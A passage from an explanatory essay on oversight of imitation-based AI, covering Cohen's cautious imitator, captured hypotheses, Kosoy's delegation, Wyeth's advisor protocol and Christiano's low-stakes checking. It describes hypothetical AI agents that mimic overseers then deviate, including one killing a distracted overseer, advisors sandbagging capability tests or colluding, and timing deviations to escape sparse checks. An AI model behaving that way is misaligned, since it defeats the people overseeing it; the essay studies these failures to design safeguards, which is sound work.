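As p approaches zero, q must approach zero too, but extremely slowly. With two possible answers, an α of 0.001, a true hypothesis with a weight of 0.1, and 1,000 steps, S is about 5 × 10^11, and the inequality rules nothing out unless p is below about one in 10^345,600. Nobody could estimate the probability of a real event that finely. The theorem shows that the design behaves in the right way, but designers could not use it to certify a system. The limit of 1 + θ on each answer is far more informative, especially for answers that the overseer would never give.

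Cohen and colleagues also bound the divergence between the imitator's history and the overseer's. This divergence measures how much evidence someone watching the imitator would gather, on average, that it was not the overseer. The bound grows with the number of steps to the power 2/3, so going from 1,000 steps to a million raises it about a hundredfold, while the divergence allowed per step falls tenfold. A commenter asked how much training data would bring the total down to a chosen small value, and Cohen answered that no amount of data would make his bound approach zero.

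That matters for HCH because Christiano wanted a guarantee that covered a whole tree of answers and that designers could make as tight as they liked. Cohen thought the algorithm could probably provide something close to this, but he had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the limitation lay in his proof technique rather than in the algorithm.

### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight. This is less demanding for an imitator than for an agent that has to understand the whole world. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside account of Kosoy's research, explains that such an agent cannot have a fully accurate hypothesis, because the world contains the computer that runs the agent. An imitator only has to predict one person, and Cohen notes that it can be bigger than that person. It could consider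 every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, with the usual higher weights for shorter programs.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer's description of a human will always be somewhat wrong, and that assuming one of the hypotheses is true is infeasible in many settings. They think a close approximation may be good enough but have not proved it. If no hypothesis is true, all the kept ones might share an error. They would then agree on a wrong answer, and the system would not ask the human.

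Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. The paper recommends setting it a few orders of magnitude lower but gives no general way to estimate w, which depends entirely on the prior. Asking the overseer many questions before relying on the imitator would help. If every answer eliminates half of the rival weight, 20 answers can raise the true hypothesis's weight from one in a million to about one half. Further questions stop helping once the only rivals left are captured hypotheses, whose predictions are deliberately matched to the overseer's answers. The number of queries the imitator then needs depends on the weight of the captured hypotheses relative to the true one.

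Some of the theorems also require what the paper calls fairness, meaning that the same answer has the same consequences whether the imitator or the overseer gave it. Kosoy pointed out that the imitator giving an answer and the overseer giving it are different physical events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. For example, colleagues who know a machine wrote an instruction might check it more carefully, or might assume someone else already has.

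### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small artificial task. An employee of a luxury travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and for each client the employee asks for each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four features, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible employees, each of which is one hypothesis. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

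The researchers set α to 10^(−14) and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It queried the employee an average of 486.75 times (±52.63), and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation on 37.5% of the steps, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept hypotheses still assigned one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

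In practice, the imitator needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the limit S for this task is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum it limits could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length even if the imitator queried at every step. However, the experiment did not test resistance to capture. Each hypothesis has fixed probabilities, so none can predict well for a while and then deviate, and the true hypothesis is always in the set.

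### Ten billion policies and an overseer with a hammer

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman tried to construct a case in which the design fails. Holtman imagined 10 billion hypotheses with equal weight. One is true, and each of the others has a different goal. These others all know that the overseer will smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves, so they do exactly what the overseer expects. They can also all foresee a moment when the overseer is distracted. At that moment they all choose the same action, which kills the overseer, and they pursue their separate goals only afterwards.

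Suppose α is 10^(−4). When all weights are equal, the hypothesis ranked nth has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n, so the imitator keeps only the first 10,000. Because it breaks ties arbitrarily, the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The kept hypotheses almost certainly all agree on the fatal action, in which case the imitator takes it without asking the human.

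With α at 10^(−11), the imitator keeps all 10 billion hypotheses. The true hypothesis gives the fatal action a probability of zero, so the imitator queries the overseer instead, and the answer eliminates all the other hypotheses at once. Holtman accepted that this provably solves the problem, in at least some senses of "the problem", when α is smaller than one divided by the number of hypotheses. If the overseer's answers are partly random, α should be smaller still, because at 10^(−11) the general guarantee is only a 90% chance of keeping the true hypothesis.

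A smaller α has two drawbacks. Lowering it from 10^(−4) to 10^(−11) multiplies the limit on queries by 10^21. Holtman's agents would cause only one query because they all deviate together, but agents that deviate on different questions could cause far more. The kept set can also contain up to 1/α hypotheses, and the imitator has to compare all their predictions before each answer.

Designers could use a different rule for which hypotheses to keep. The reward-seeking agent in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper, which inspired the use of the lowest probability, keeps just enough of the heaviest hypotheses to cover a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95%. In Holtman's case, it would keep 9.5 billion hypotheses, probably including the true one. But if a single captured hypothesis held 99.9% of the weight, the agent would keep only that one, whereas the newer imitator with α at 10^(−4) would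 also keep a true hypothesis that held the remaining 0.1%.

Holtman drew a further lesson from the case where α is too large. Once the overseer is dead, every query returns no action, so hypotheses that predict anything else lose weight and the imitator eventually learns to do nothing. Its behaviour converges to the overseer's only because the overseer is dead. Long-run convergence is therefore no evidence that the imitator was safe before it converged, and safety has to come from keeping the true hypothesis in the set from the start.

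### Kosoy's earlier work on delegation

Kosoy had already used queries to protect agents that seek rewards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies traps, situations that permanently ruin an agent's prospects. In one example, action a earns a point at every step, while action b leads to a state that never earns anything again. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot safely find out by experiment. Most earlier guarantees assumed that there were no traps or that the agent could start again, but neither assumption holds for surgery or flying a spaceship.

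Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the advisor, and the agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. From time to time it draws a hypothesis at random according to weight and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in the same situation, and delegates if one does.

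The guarantee holds only if one of a finite number of hypotheses is true, the advisor never enters a trap, and the advisor takes a best action with at least some minimum probability. Under these conditions, if the agent plans over a period 10,000 times longer, its average loss per step falls about tenfold and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the share of steps that need the advisor becomes very small.

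The agent can act in a situation without first seeing the advisor handle it. As Kosoy explained in a correction to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the agent takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take in that situation. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of situations. An imitator of the overseer needs this property too, because it will rarely get the same question twice.

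Cohen asked what happens if the advisor enters a trap with probability one in a billion. Nothing in the 2019 paper then limits how often the agent enters the trap, because only a probability of exactly zero triggers delegation. Kosoy thought the result was easy to extend to small probabilities and attributed the difference to the agents' aims. Cohen's imitator only has to resemble the human, whereas Kosoy's agent tries to do better than its advisor and so needs stronger assumptions. An earlier version required the advisor to choose the best action more often than any other, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed that condition.

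Kosoy calls the general method "confidence thresholds". The system acts alone only when its hypotheses agree closely enough. Kosoy suggested applying it to neural networks by training a population of them and checking how well they agree, but said this would have no formal guarantee. Kosoy also saw early on that delegation might help against captured hypotheses. The essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent eventually does well with any prior that includes the truth, even if an adversary controls part of the prior. It leaves open how much damage the adversary could do before then.

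### Harm that a query cannot prevent

The imitator has to run a captured hypothesis to find out what it predicts, and running any program has physical effects, such as heating the chip, taking time and switching memory cells on and off. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy warned that agents might do harm through these side effects however the imitator treats their predictions. Cohen agreed that this was worth noting. The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This would make it much harder for the agents to plan what their computation does to the hardware.

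Waiting for the overseer can also be dangerous. Kosoy assumed that replacing a safe answer with a query never makes a system unsafe, but said that people should question this. Christiano worried that all systems that defer to humans might stop at the same time. If such systems ran hospitals and power grids, agents could cause great harm just by triggering queries during an emergency. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that studies how to organize the world, rather than with trillions of machines that wait for human instructions.

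Even occasional queries add up in a large tree. If each call in the finite tree of HCH has a one-in-10,000 chance of querying the overseer, the 1,111,111 calls will produce about 111 queries for each answer at the root. If each query takes an hour, the overseer will need nearly three weeks of full-time work to answer them.

The value of a query also depends on the person who answers it. The imitator treats whatever the overseer says as correct, so if its earlier answers have misled the overseer, the true hypothesis then describes a misled person. Limits on single answers do not fully prevent this. Kosoy noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For instance, an overseer might give any one of a hundred slightly one-sided summaries but would never give all hundred in a row.

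*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally treats "corrupt" states, in which someone has sabotaged the advisor's connection to the agent, manipulated the advisor or taken the advisor's place. The agent can learn to avoid such states if the advisor already avoids them as though the worst possible outcome would follow. Kosoy called this assumption much too strong. It requires the advisor to recognize manipulation before it happens, which people often fail to do.

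Iterated amplification creates the same problem even when no one manipulates the human. A[0]'s queries go to a person working alone, but each later model's queries go to an overseer who works with the previous model. The overseer's replies can therefore repeat that model's faults, such as understating the cost of tunnelling.

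## The case for raising capability in small steps

In iterated amplification, later queries go to an overseer who relies on the previous model. The overseer's replies are useful only while the overseer can tell good advice from bad. Designers can try to preserve that ability by keeping each distillation step small, so that the new model is only slightly more capable than the overseer and the current model working together. The overseer may then still be able to judge the new model's answers. The honest version of the new model may also be easy to describe given the current one, in which case an inductor should give it a high weight.

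### Judging a slightly stronger model

Suppose A[3] estimates the total cost of a transit line. An overseer with A[2] can ask for the cost of each part, add them up and compare the sum with A[3]'s estimate. If the designers had jumped from A[0] to A[6], the overseer would have to reconstruct the work of about a million human calls with help from a model equivalent to only one call.

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how the capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees affects oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). Language models played four games in which one model tries to get away with something, such as hiding a backdoor in a program, and another tries to stop it. The researchers rated the models in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They then considered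 a chain in which each model that passes oversight becomes the overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Their formula shows that smaller steps help only up to a point, after which the risk of an extra contest outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability, one step succeeds 15% of the time, two steps 18% and four steps 14%. With an 800-point advantage and a total gap of 1,600 points, one step succeeds 1% of the time, nine steps 78% and twenty steps 73%.

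For a model 400 points more capable than the overseer, Engels and colleagues estimate oversight success rates of 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and about 10% in the other two games. The calculation assumes that the opponent tries to win at every step, but agents in a captured hypothesis could behave perfectly until the last one.

### Dividing 60 bits among six models

The second benefit concerns the number of times the imitator has to query the overseer. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which this number is as large as one over the true hypothesis's weight. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,024 decisions that could each cause a catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses give the same disastrous answer and only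 the true one disagrees. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. Because the imitator sees one hypothesis against all the others every time, it has to query the overseer on all 1,024 decisions.

Christiano thought the true hypothesis's initial weight was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would require an absurd number of queries. He concluded that designers must first condition on relevant facts until the true hypothesis is probable enough. They could also condition on the current model. If the inductor's programs can call the current model as a subroutine, they only need to describe how the next model differs from it.

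Suppose that describing the final model given the first takes 60 bits, divided evenly among the steps. Suppose also that each step needs exactly 1/w queries, where w is the true model's weight at that step, and that the answers identify the true model before the next step begins.

| Number of steps | Bits per step | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2^60, or about 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 30 | about 2.1 billion |
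| 3 | 20 | about 3.1 million |
| 6 | 10 | 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 |
| 12 | 5 | 384 |
| 20 | 3 | 160 |
| 60 | 1 | 120 |

At an hour per answer, 6,144 queries would take the overseer about three years of full-time work, while the single leap would take hundreds of trillions of years. The description is 60 bits long either way, but small steps let the designers work it out in parts. Similarly, a thief opening a lock with six dials of 1,024 positions each needs at most 6,144 tries if every dial clicks at the right position, but may need 2^60 if the lock gives no sign until all six are right.

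The difference is even larger under the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for their imitator. The designers must set the caution parameter α below the true hypothesis's weight, so Cohen and colleagues describe their limit on querying as effectively proportional to the fourth power of one over that weight. Leaving out constants, the limit is 2^240 for a single leap and 6 × 2^40, or about 6.6 trillion, for six steps, which is far smaller but still impractical.

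### When the saving is real

Ordinary learning can often cover 60 bits without small steps, because 60 answers are enough if each eliminates half of the rival weight. Cohen called Christiano's case "pretty preposterous" as a description of early learning. He argued that if the first observation were a whole paragraph, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth would have predicted something else. The number of queries is then proportional to the number of bits, and dividing the bits among several models doesn't reduce the total number of queries.

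Small steps help most when the rival hypotheses almost always agree with the true one and err one at a time. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the worst case for training on past answers, because each answer raises the true hypothesis's weight only slightly. Captured hypotheses might behave this way, but it is unclear whether agents in different hypotheses would choose different moments to deviate.

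Cohen expected many of the agents to deviate at the same moments, because some decisions matter far more than others. Spreading out would use up the overseer's time and might eventually lead the designers to relax their caution, but agents who deviate early lose influence, and the benefit goes to those who wait. Christiano replied that if the designers will make only a billion queries and there are a billion competent captured hypotheses, some of the billion best opportunities must go unguarded unless the agents make mistakes. Cohen answered that the imitator queries whenever a deviation causes disagreement, so no opportunity is unguarded in advance. They did not settle this, so the scaling in the table is best read as a pessimistic assumption about the rivals.

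The even split is also doubtful, because most of the description may be needed for the first model, which has to imitate a human. Once the inductor has an accurate model of the overseer, the next target is that overseer consulting the current model, which might take very few extra bits to describe. Small steps between later models do not shorten the description of the human.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth suggests a way to make the first step gradual. The imitator would receive detailed measurements of the person's brain along with each situation. At first the measurements would be so recent that they almost reveal the person's choice. As training went on, the designers would supply older measurements, so the imitator would have to work out more of the person's thinking itself. Wyeth is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than behaving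 like one, so a successful predictor may have to be smarter than the person. If the task stays easy enough, a direct simulation of the person may do as well as a smarter predictor. The measurements must contain everything relevant about the outside world, or the imitator will have to predict that world too, and Wyeth considers this a large obstacle.

### Captured hypotheses across several steps

The six-step calculation assumes that false hypotheses make wrong predictions during each step. Suppose that of the 1,024 hypotheses in the first step, one is true, one is captured and the other 1,022 are ordinary mistakes. The overseer's answers eliminate the ordinary mistakes, which leaves the true and captured hypotheses with half the weight each. If the agents keep matching the overseer in later steps, and extending their hypothesis takes as many bits each time as extending the true one, the weights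 are still equal after the sixth step.

Bayes' rule gives hypotheses the same final weights whether a set of answers arrives in one batch or six. Small steps can produce new evidence, but this does not help if the agents predict that evidence too. Conditioning on the current model does not necessarily favour the truth either, because the agents can also study that model, and a program that contains them may need no new instructions to match the model's successor.

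The agents also have a reason to wait. A[1] can do little that a patient person could not do, whereas people may let A[6] design power grids. A captured hypothesis that survives to the last round can deviate in the most capable model, where the overseer is least able to notice. Small steps do give some protection against impatient agents. If they deviate in the first or second round, the overseer can still understand the answer, and a query can eliminate them before they gain much influence.

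### More rounds and the growth of errors

Each round can also add errors to the training answers. But designers who choose smaller steps would probably also use fewer calls per answer, which slows the growth of errors. Twenty rounds with two calls per answer produce a model that represents 2,097,151 human calls, a little under twice as many as six rounds with ten. The worst-case error is larger by the same factor.

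Smaller steps can even help an overseer who catches mistakes. With two calls per answer, errors stay bounded if the overseer catches more than half of the wrong sub-answers. With ten calls, the threshold is more than nine in ten. If one wrong sub-answer in five misleads the overseer, the upper limit on error after twenty rounds of two calls is less than twice the error of a single distillation, compared with 127 times after six rounds of ten. An overseer who has only two sub-answers may depend more heavily on each, which would reduce this benefit. The benefit disappears if captured agents choose deviations that the overseer can't detect.

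Smaller steps do not reduce every risk in a round of training. If every round has a 1% chance of a serious training mistake, six rounds have a 5.9% chance of at least one, and twenty rounds have an 18.2% chance. Based on the table of queries, most of the reduction in queries appears to come from the first few divisions. Going from one step to six removes about 10^18 queries, and going from twelve to sixty removes 264.

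### Wyeth's slightly smarter advisor

In 2025 Wyeth made small steps the centre of an alignment plan called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation. He considers HCH and iterated amplification too unstable to work as they are, and his plan tries to stabilize the amplification step. It starts with a principal, a person whose values the designers endorse, and repeats the following cycle:

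1. Engineers build an advisor slightly more intelligent than the principal and train it to give advice that the principal can use.
2. The principal consults the advisor under a protocol, a set of rules for deciding what to ask and which advice to accept. The protocol should ensure that advice the principal chooses to consult does no harm in expectation.
3. An imitator learns from records of what the principal and advisor do together.
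4. The imitator becomes the principal for the next, slightly smarter advisor.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this differs from iterated amplification, which gains intelligence by combining many calls to an existing model. Wyeth's advisors gain it from general-purpose training that could produce something far smarter, but the engineers deliberately stop early. Wyeth agreed and added that the advisor's training with the principal also matters.

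The protocol treats the advisor as a possible enemy. In one of Wyeth's examples, the principal chooses between a certain $6 and a gamble on ten coded numbers. A computer picks one of the ten at random and pays $10 if a particular digit of the decoded number is 1. The principal cannot break the code and gives each number an even chance of paying, so the gamble seems to be worth $5. If the advisor decodes seven of the numbers and shows that all seven pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the principal should take it. If the advisor shows only five that pay, the principal should be wary, because the advisor may have decoded all ten and concealed five that do not pay, which would make the gamble worth only $5.

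In a second version, the other five numbers use a code that the principal has good reason to think the advisor cannot break. The advisor then cannot have chosen what to conceal, so the chance of winning on those five is still even. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10, or $7.50, and the principal can safely accept. The advisor must be only slightly smarter than the principal, because a much smarter one might break both codes, and the same five decoded numbers would then no longer justify the gamble.

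In early rounds the advisor would mostly try to prove or disprove mathematical statements that the principal chooses. A computer would check each proof, and the principal would learn only whether the advisor succeeded. The advisor could still mislead the principal by failing on purpose, but a hundred requests would give it at most a hundred yes-or-no choices. The principal could also use each advisor to look for security holes in the software that will contain the next one.

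Byrnes objected that successive advisors might share a harmful goal and cooperate to manipulate the principal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because each advisor would come from a separate training run, and he would not let them exchange messages or design the next protocol unsupervised. Separate runs offer less protection if every advisor is an inductor with the same prior, because the same captured hypothesis could have the most weight in each.

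### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Byrnes's main objection is to the third step of the cycle. He thinks imitation can copy what a person knows at a given time but not how that person learns over weeks and months. If so, a human principal could become an expert in a new field but their successor could not, and each distillation would lose capability.

Such a loss would be especially damaging with small steps. Suppose advisors can add 60 points in total, and each distillation loses 3. Six steps of 10 points leave a net gain of 42, twelve steps of 5 leave 24, and twenty steps of 3 leave nothing.

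Wyeth agreed that current imitation is not good enough for his plan. But he mainly fears AI systems that cope well with unfamiliar situations, and he saw no reason imitators would acquire that ability much later than other systems. Byrnes replied that other kinds of training could produce it without imitation. Even if no human had ever played Go, leaving a program nobody to imitate, the program could still learn by playing against itself.

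Byrnes also argued that adding a separate method of continual learning might solve the capability problem but would leave a gap in the case for safety. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe, and that argument does not cover what the system learns afterwards. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained to maximize its score. Wyeth answered that he wants a system trained only to imitate, which would learn new things because the person it imitates would learn them.

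Byrnes expanded on his objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that watches another program learn an Atari game over a million rounds of practice. The designers then freeze the transformer's parameters and have it imitate the learner. It has to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other program's parameters without changing its own. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying category theory, but not the process of spending years building a new field.

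The limitation is practical. Byrnes accepts that an ideal inductor would not have it, because its hypotheses include every learning algorithm. But he argues that real systems would need far too much computation to search for the right one. He estimates that even ambitious published searches cover spaces of only about 100 bits. Wyeth replied that an imitator with a strong learning algorithm of its own could learn to run the person's algorithm, even if the copy learned more slowly, and he saw no principled reason why this should be impractical.

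One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a model could learn by writing notes to itself. Byrnes proposed testing this by training a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model would be unable to build on the textbooks, because it would read its own notes with the same unchanged parameters. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote. His objection is a strong argument against relying on an imitator with frozen parameters, but it doesn't settle whether future imitators can keep updating themselves with imitation as their only objective.

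### Whether a protocol can rule out harm

Another commenter thought the second step was the hard part. Harm depends on human values, which are complex and change as people reflect on them. The commenter suggested that the shortest description of those values might be the human genome, which is nearly a gigabyte, and doubted that anyone could prove useful theorems about something so large.

Wyeth replied that the protocol does not need a description of human values. The proof only has to show that the principal is no worse off by the principal's own standards, and it should work for any principal. In the gamble, for example, the reasoning is the same whether the prize is money or anything else the principal wants. Wyeth also wants guarantees about expected results, which do not require proving everything that will follow from a piece of advice.

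This answers the point about complexity, but not the one about change. If advice changes what the principal wants, a guarantee by the principal's own standards is incomplete until we specify whether those are the standards held before or after the advice. The gamble also has known prizes and a short list of outcomes, unlike an overseer's question about how to design a transit system. Wyeth acknowledged that most of the mathematics, including the protocol itself, had yet to be worked out.

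### Knowing how large a step is

The plan also requires engineers to know how capable an advisor is before anyone relies on it. Wyeth had counted on rigorous tests of capability, but in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he finds it very hard to imagine how to verify that a confined advisor is no smarter than expected. An advisor could appear weaker than it is by failing some tests on purpose.

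He later added a note to the original proposal saying he doubted it was workable as it stood, for reasons related to his post *Paradigms for computation*. The post argues that a language model's initial training builds a huge and largely incomprehensible learner that has done much of its work before anyone asks it a question. This undermines the second version of the gamble. A code that would take the advisor years to break from scratch may be easy to break if training has already stored the results of the necessary calculations, and limiting the advisor's computing time during the consultation would not prevent that.

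Even a perfect protocol would leave the distillation step exposed to capture. The protocol can protect the principal from a hostile advisor, but the next principal is an imitator trained on their joint record, and a captured hypothesis can match that record too. Wyeth was inclined to leave faithful imitation to skilled machine-learning engineers, though he could not rule out that the problem was intractable. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everything is done right, but thought the failure was reasonably likely to happen near human-level capability, where people might still recover.

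## The case for keeping each imitated answer low-stakes

Whether people can recover from a failure, as Wyeth hopes, depends on how much harm wrong answers do before anyone corrects them. If designers can keep that harm small, they do not have to prevent every deviation. A captured hypothesis loses weight whenever a check contradicts it, so its agents can deviate only a limited number of times. If each deviation does little harm, the total harm is limited too.

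Christiano argued for this approach in a 2016 Arbital essay, *Handling adversarial errors*. He saw three ways to deal with a learner that might fail at the worst possible moment. Designers could abandon learning from examples, understand it far better, or build systems that can withstand a small number of such failures. He thought the last option was by far the least demanding.

### What makes a setting low-stakes

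In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans, because retraining would come too late.

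In his formal version, T is the total number of decisions, and ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, assuming the system makes good decisions from then on. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by at most a constant times ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and each can do at most 10 units of harm, so the most harm possible is 10 million units. If the system learns from each decision before making the next, the formula gives 10,000 units, ignoring the constant. If it learns from each decision only after making 1,000 more, the formula gives 10 million, which is the worst case and so guarantees nothing. A setting is therefore low-stakes only if the harm that can happen before retraining is small compared with the total harm possible.

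To argue that retraining is enough, Christiano changes one decision at a time. He starts with a run in which an aligned system makes every decision, then lets the actual system make the first decision, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds the loss from one decision, and these losses sum to the total, so training that keeps each one low on average keeps the total low. When unfamiliar questions arrive, the system may answer badly for a while, but it adapts as it trains on them. The √T rate comes from a theorem that does not cover neural networks, and for those Christiano offers it only as a reasonable expectation.

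### How many deviations the agents can afford

The limit is easiest to derive for an overseer who always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. Suppose the imitator gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. The designers check 1% of its answers, chosen at random after it gives them, and the imitator updates its weights only on those.

The imitator discards every hypothesis that a check contradicts. Each deviation that a check reveals then removes at least half of the remaining weight, as in the simplest case of Solomonoff's guarantee. If a true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000), checks can reveal at most 1,000 deviations. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the matching limit of log₂ K mistakes for a majority vote among K equally trusted experts, one of whom is always right.

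Each deviation has a 1% chance of being checked, whatever the agents do, so the expected number of revealed deviations is 1% of the expected total. Since checks can reveal at most 1,000 deviations, the expected total is at most 100,000. The actual number could be higher by chance, but the probability that it exceeds 110,000 is only about one in a thousand. The limit does not depend on how many questions the imitator answers.

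If the designers can tolerate 1,000,000 units of total harm, they can allow up to 10 units per deviation. They can allow more per deviation if they check more often.

| Share of answers checked | Limit on expected deviations | Harm each may do | Checks per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 unit | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 units | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 units | 100,000 |
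| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 |

Christiano sometimes had much rarer checks in mind. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a human with a probability of perhaps 0.001% and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. The human can spend a long time on the few questions they receive, and a whole democracy could even take the human's place. At that rate, however, the limit in this example rises to 100 million deviations, and each must cause a loss of no more than a hundredth of a unit.

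The limit also holds for longer answers if the imitator writes them one bit at a time, always choosing the bit with more weight behind it. At the first wrong bit, at least half of the weight that had agreed with the text so far backs that bit, so a check that reveals a wrong answer still removes at least half of the total.

### Why tolerating deviations is so much cheaper

The limit on how many deviations checks can reveal grows with the logarithm of the true hypothesis's inverse weight. Making the true hypothesis 100 bits longer would divide its weight by about 10^30, but checks could reveal at most 100 more deviations. In Christiano's hard case for ruling out every deviation, the number of queries grows in proportion to the inverse weight, so the same 100 bits would multiply the number of queries by about 10^30.

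The difference arises because queries and deviations have different triggers. A cautious imitator may have to query the overseer because one hypothesis with a tiny weight predicts a different answer from the rest, and the overseer's answer may eliminate only that hypothesis. A deviation happens only when at least half of the weight is on hypotheses that predict the wrong answer, so each deviation that a check reveals eliminates a large share of the weight.

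Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* explains that a learner's losses can grow with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses if it can see how well every hypothesis would have done. If it can judge a hypothesis only by trying it, its losses typically grow with the number itself. Predicting the overseer is the easier kind of problem because one answer from the overseer tests every hypothesis at once.

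### When no hypothesis is exactly true

A real imitator may have no perfect hypothesis, and the rule above would eventually discard even a very good one. Another rule instead halves the weight of each hypothesis that a check contradicts. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) shows that under this rule, each mistake by the majority removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best honest hypothesis starts with weight 2^(−1,000) and is wrong on m of the checked answers, checks can reveal at most about 2.41 × (1,000 + m) deviations. If m is 100, the limit is about 2,650.

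This is a modest drawback if the number of errors is fixed, but an honest hypothesis that is slightly wrong about people will keep making errors. Agents can exploit this because their relative weight doubles each time a check contradicts the honest hypothesis and not theirs, and that gain can offset the loss from one revealed deviation later. They could therefore deviate about as often as the honest hypothesis errs, and choose the questions where deviating matters most.

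Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that earns a "point" whenever it predicts some trivial detail better than any human could, and uses one up whenever someone relies on it for an important decision. It could get every important decision wrong and still have an excellent overall record. Christiano suggested requiring the predictor to do as well as a team made up of itself and a person who overrides it on important questions, but he called this approach unsatisfying. Keeping the stakes low keeps the harm in proportion to the honest hypothesis's error rate, though it doesn't remove the problem.

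### Dividing a weighty question

In the finite tree of HCH, a single sub-answer can decide a question worth billions of dollars. Suppose the overseer at the root must choose between two transit designs, and the one with a tunnel actually costs $1 billion more. If one sub-answer gives the whole cost of the tunnel, a deviation in that answer can reverse the choice.

The designers could split the tunnel into 100 sections and ask for the cost of each. Suppose each section really costs about $100 million, and the computer accepts only figures between $50 million and $150 million. Altering one figure can then hide at most $50 million, so the agents must alter 20 to hide the difference. A limit of 100,000 deviations then allows at most 5,000 wrong choices of this kind instead of 100,000.

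The answer format matters as much as how the task is divided, because a number within a fixed range cannot contain the code and arguments that free text can. The designers can also favour reversible steps, such as running a trial bus service along the route before anyone digs.

The answers near the root are harder to make low-stakes. If an imitated human adds up the 100 figures and names the better design, that one answer again decides the whole question. Ordinary software could do the addition, and the real overseer could spend 11 hours answering the questions on the top two levels. Below that, the scheme works only for questions that can be split into small parts, and many judgements about evidence are harder to split than the cost of a tunnel.

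### Deviations between two updates

The weights stay the same between updates, so a captured hypothesis that controls one answer can control every answer until the next update. Suppose the imitator updates after every k answers and the agents alter all k. At least one check reveals this with probability 1 − 0.99^k, in which case the update removes at least half of the remaining weight. The maximum expected number of deviations is therefore 1,000 × k / (1 − 0.99^k).

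| Answers between updates | Limit on expected deviations | Harm each may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10 units |
| 100 | 158,000 | 6.3 units |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1 units |
| 1,111,111 (one finite tree) | 1.1 billion | 0.0009 units |

A delay of up to about 100 answers makes little difference, because the agents would expect to escape about that many checks anyway. Beyond that, the limit grows in proportion to the delay, as Christiano's formula suggests. Running many copies of an imitator at once has the same effect as a long delay. If the designers never update the deployed imitator, there is no limit. *Handling adversarial errors* gives the example of a system that trains for a month, is then used without further updates, and may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

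Designers can reduce this danger by checking the tree before anyone acts on its result, because the answers inside it do no outside harm until someone uses the answer at the root. If the agents need to alter 1,000 answers in a finite tree to change the result, checking 1% of the tree will miss all of them only about once in 23,000 trees. But that 1% is about 11,000 answers, or more than five years of work for the overseer. With only 100 checks, the overseer would miss every altered answer 91% of the time, or 1% of the time if the agents had to alter 50,000 answers. A few checks are therefore enough only if the designers have spread the decision across a very large number of answers.

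### Harmless answers that add up

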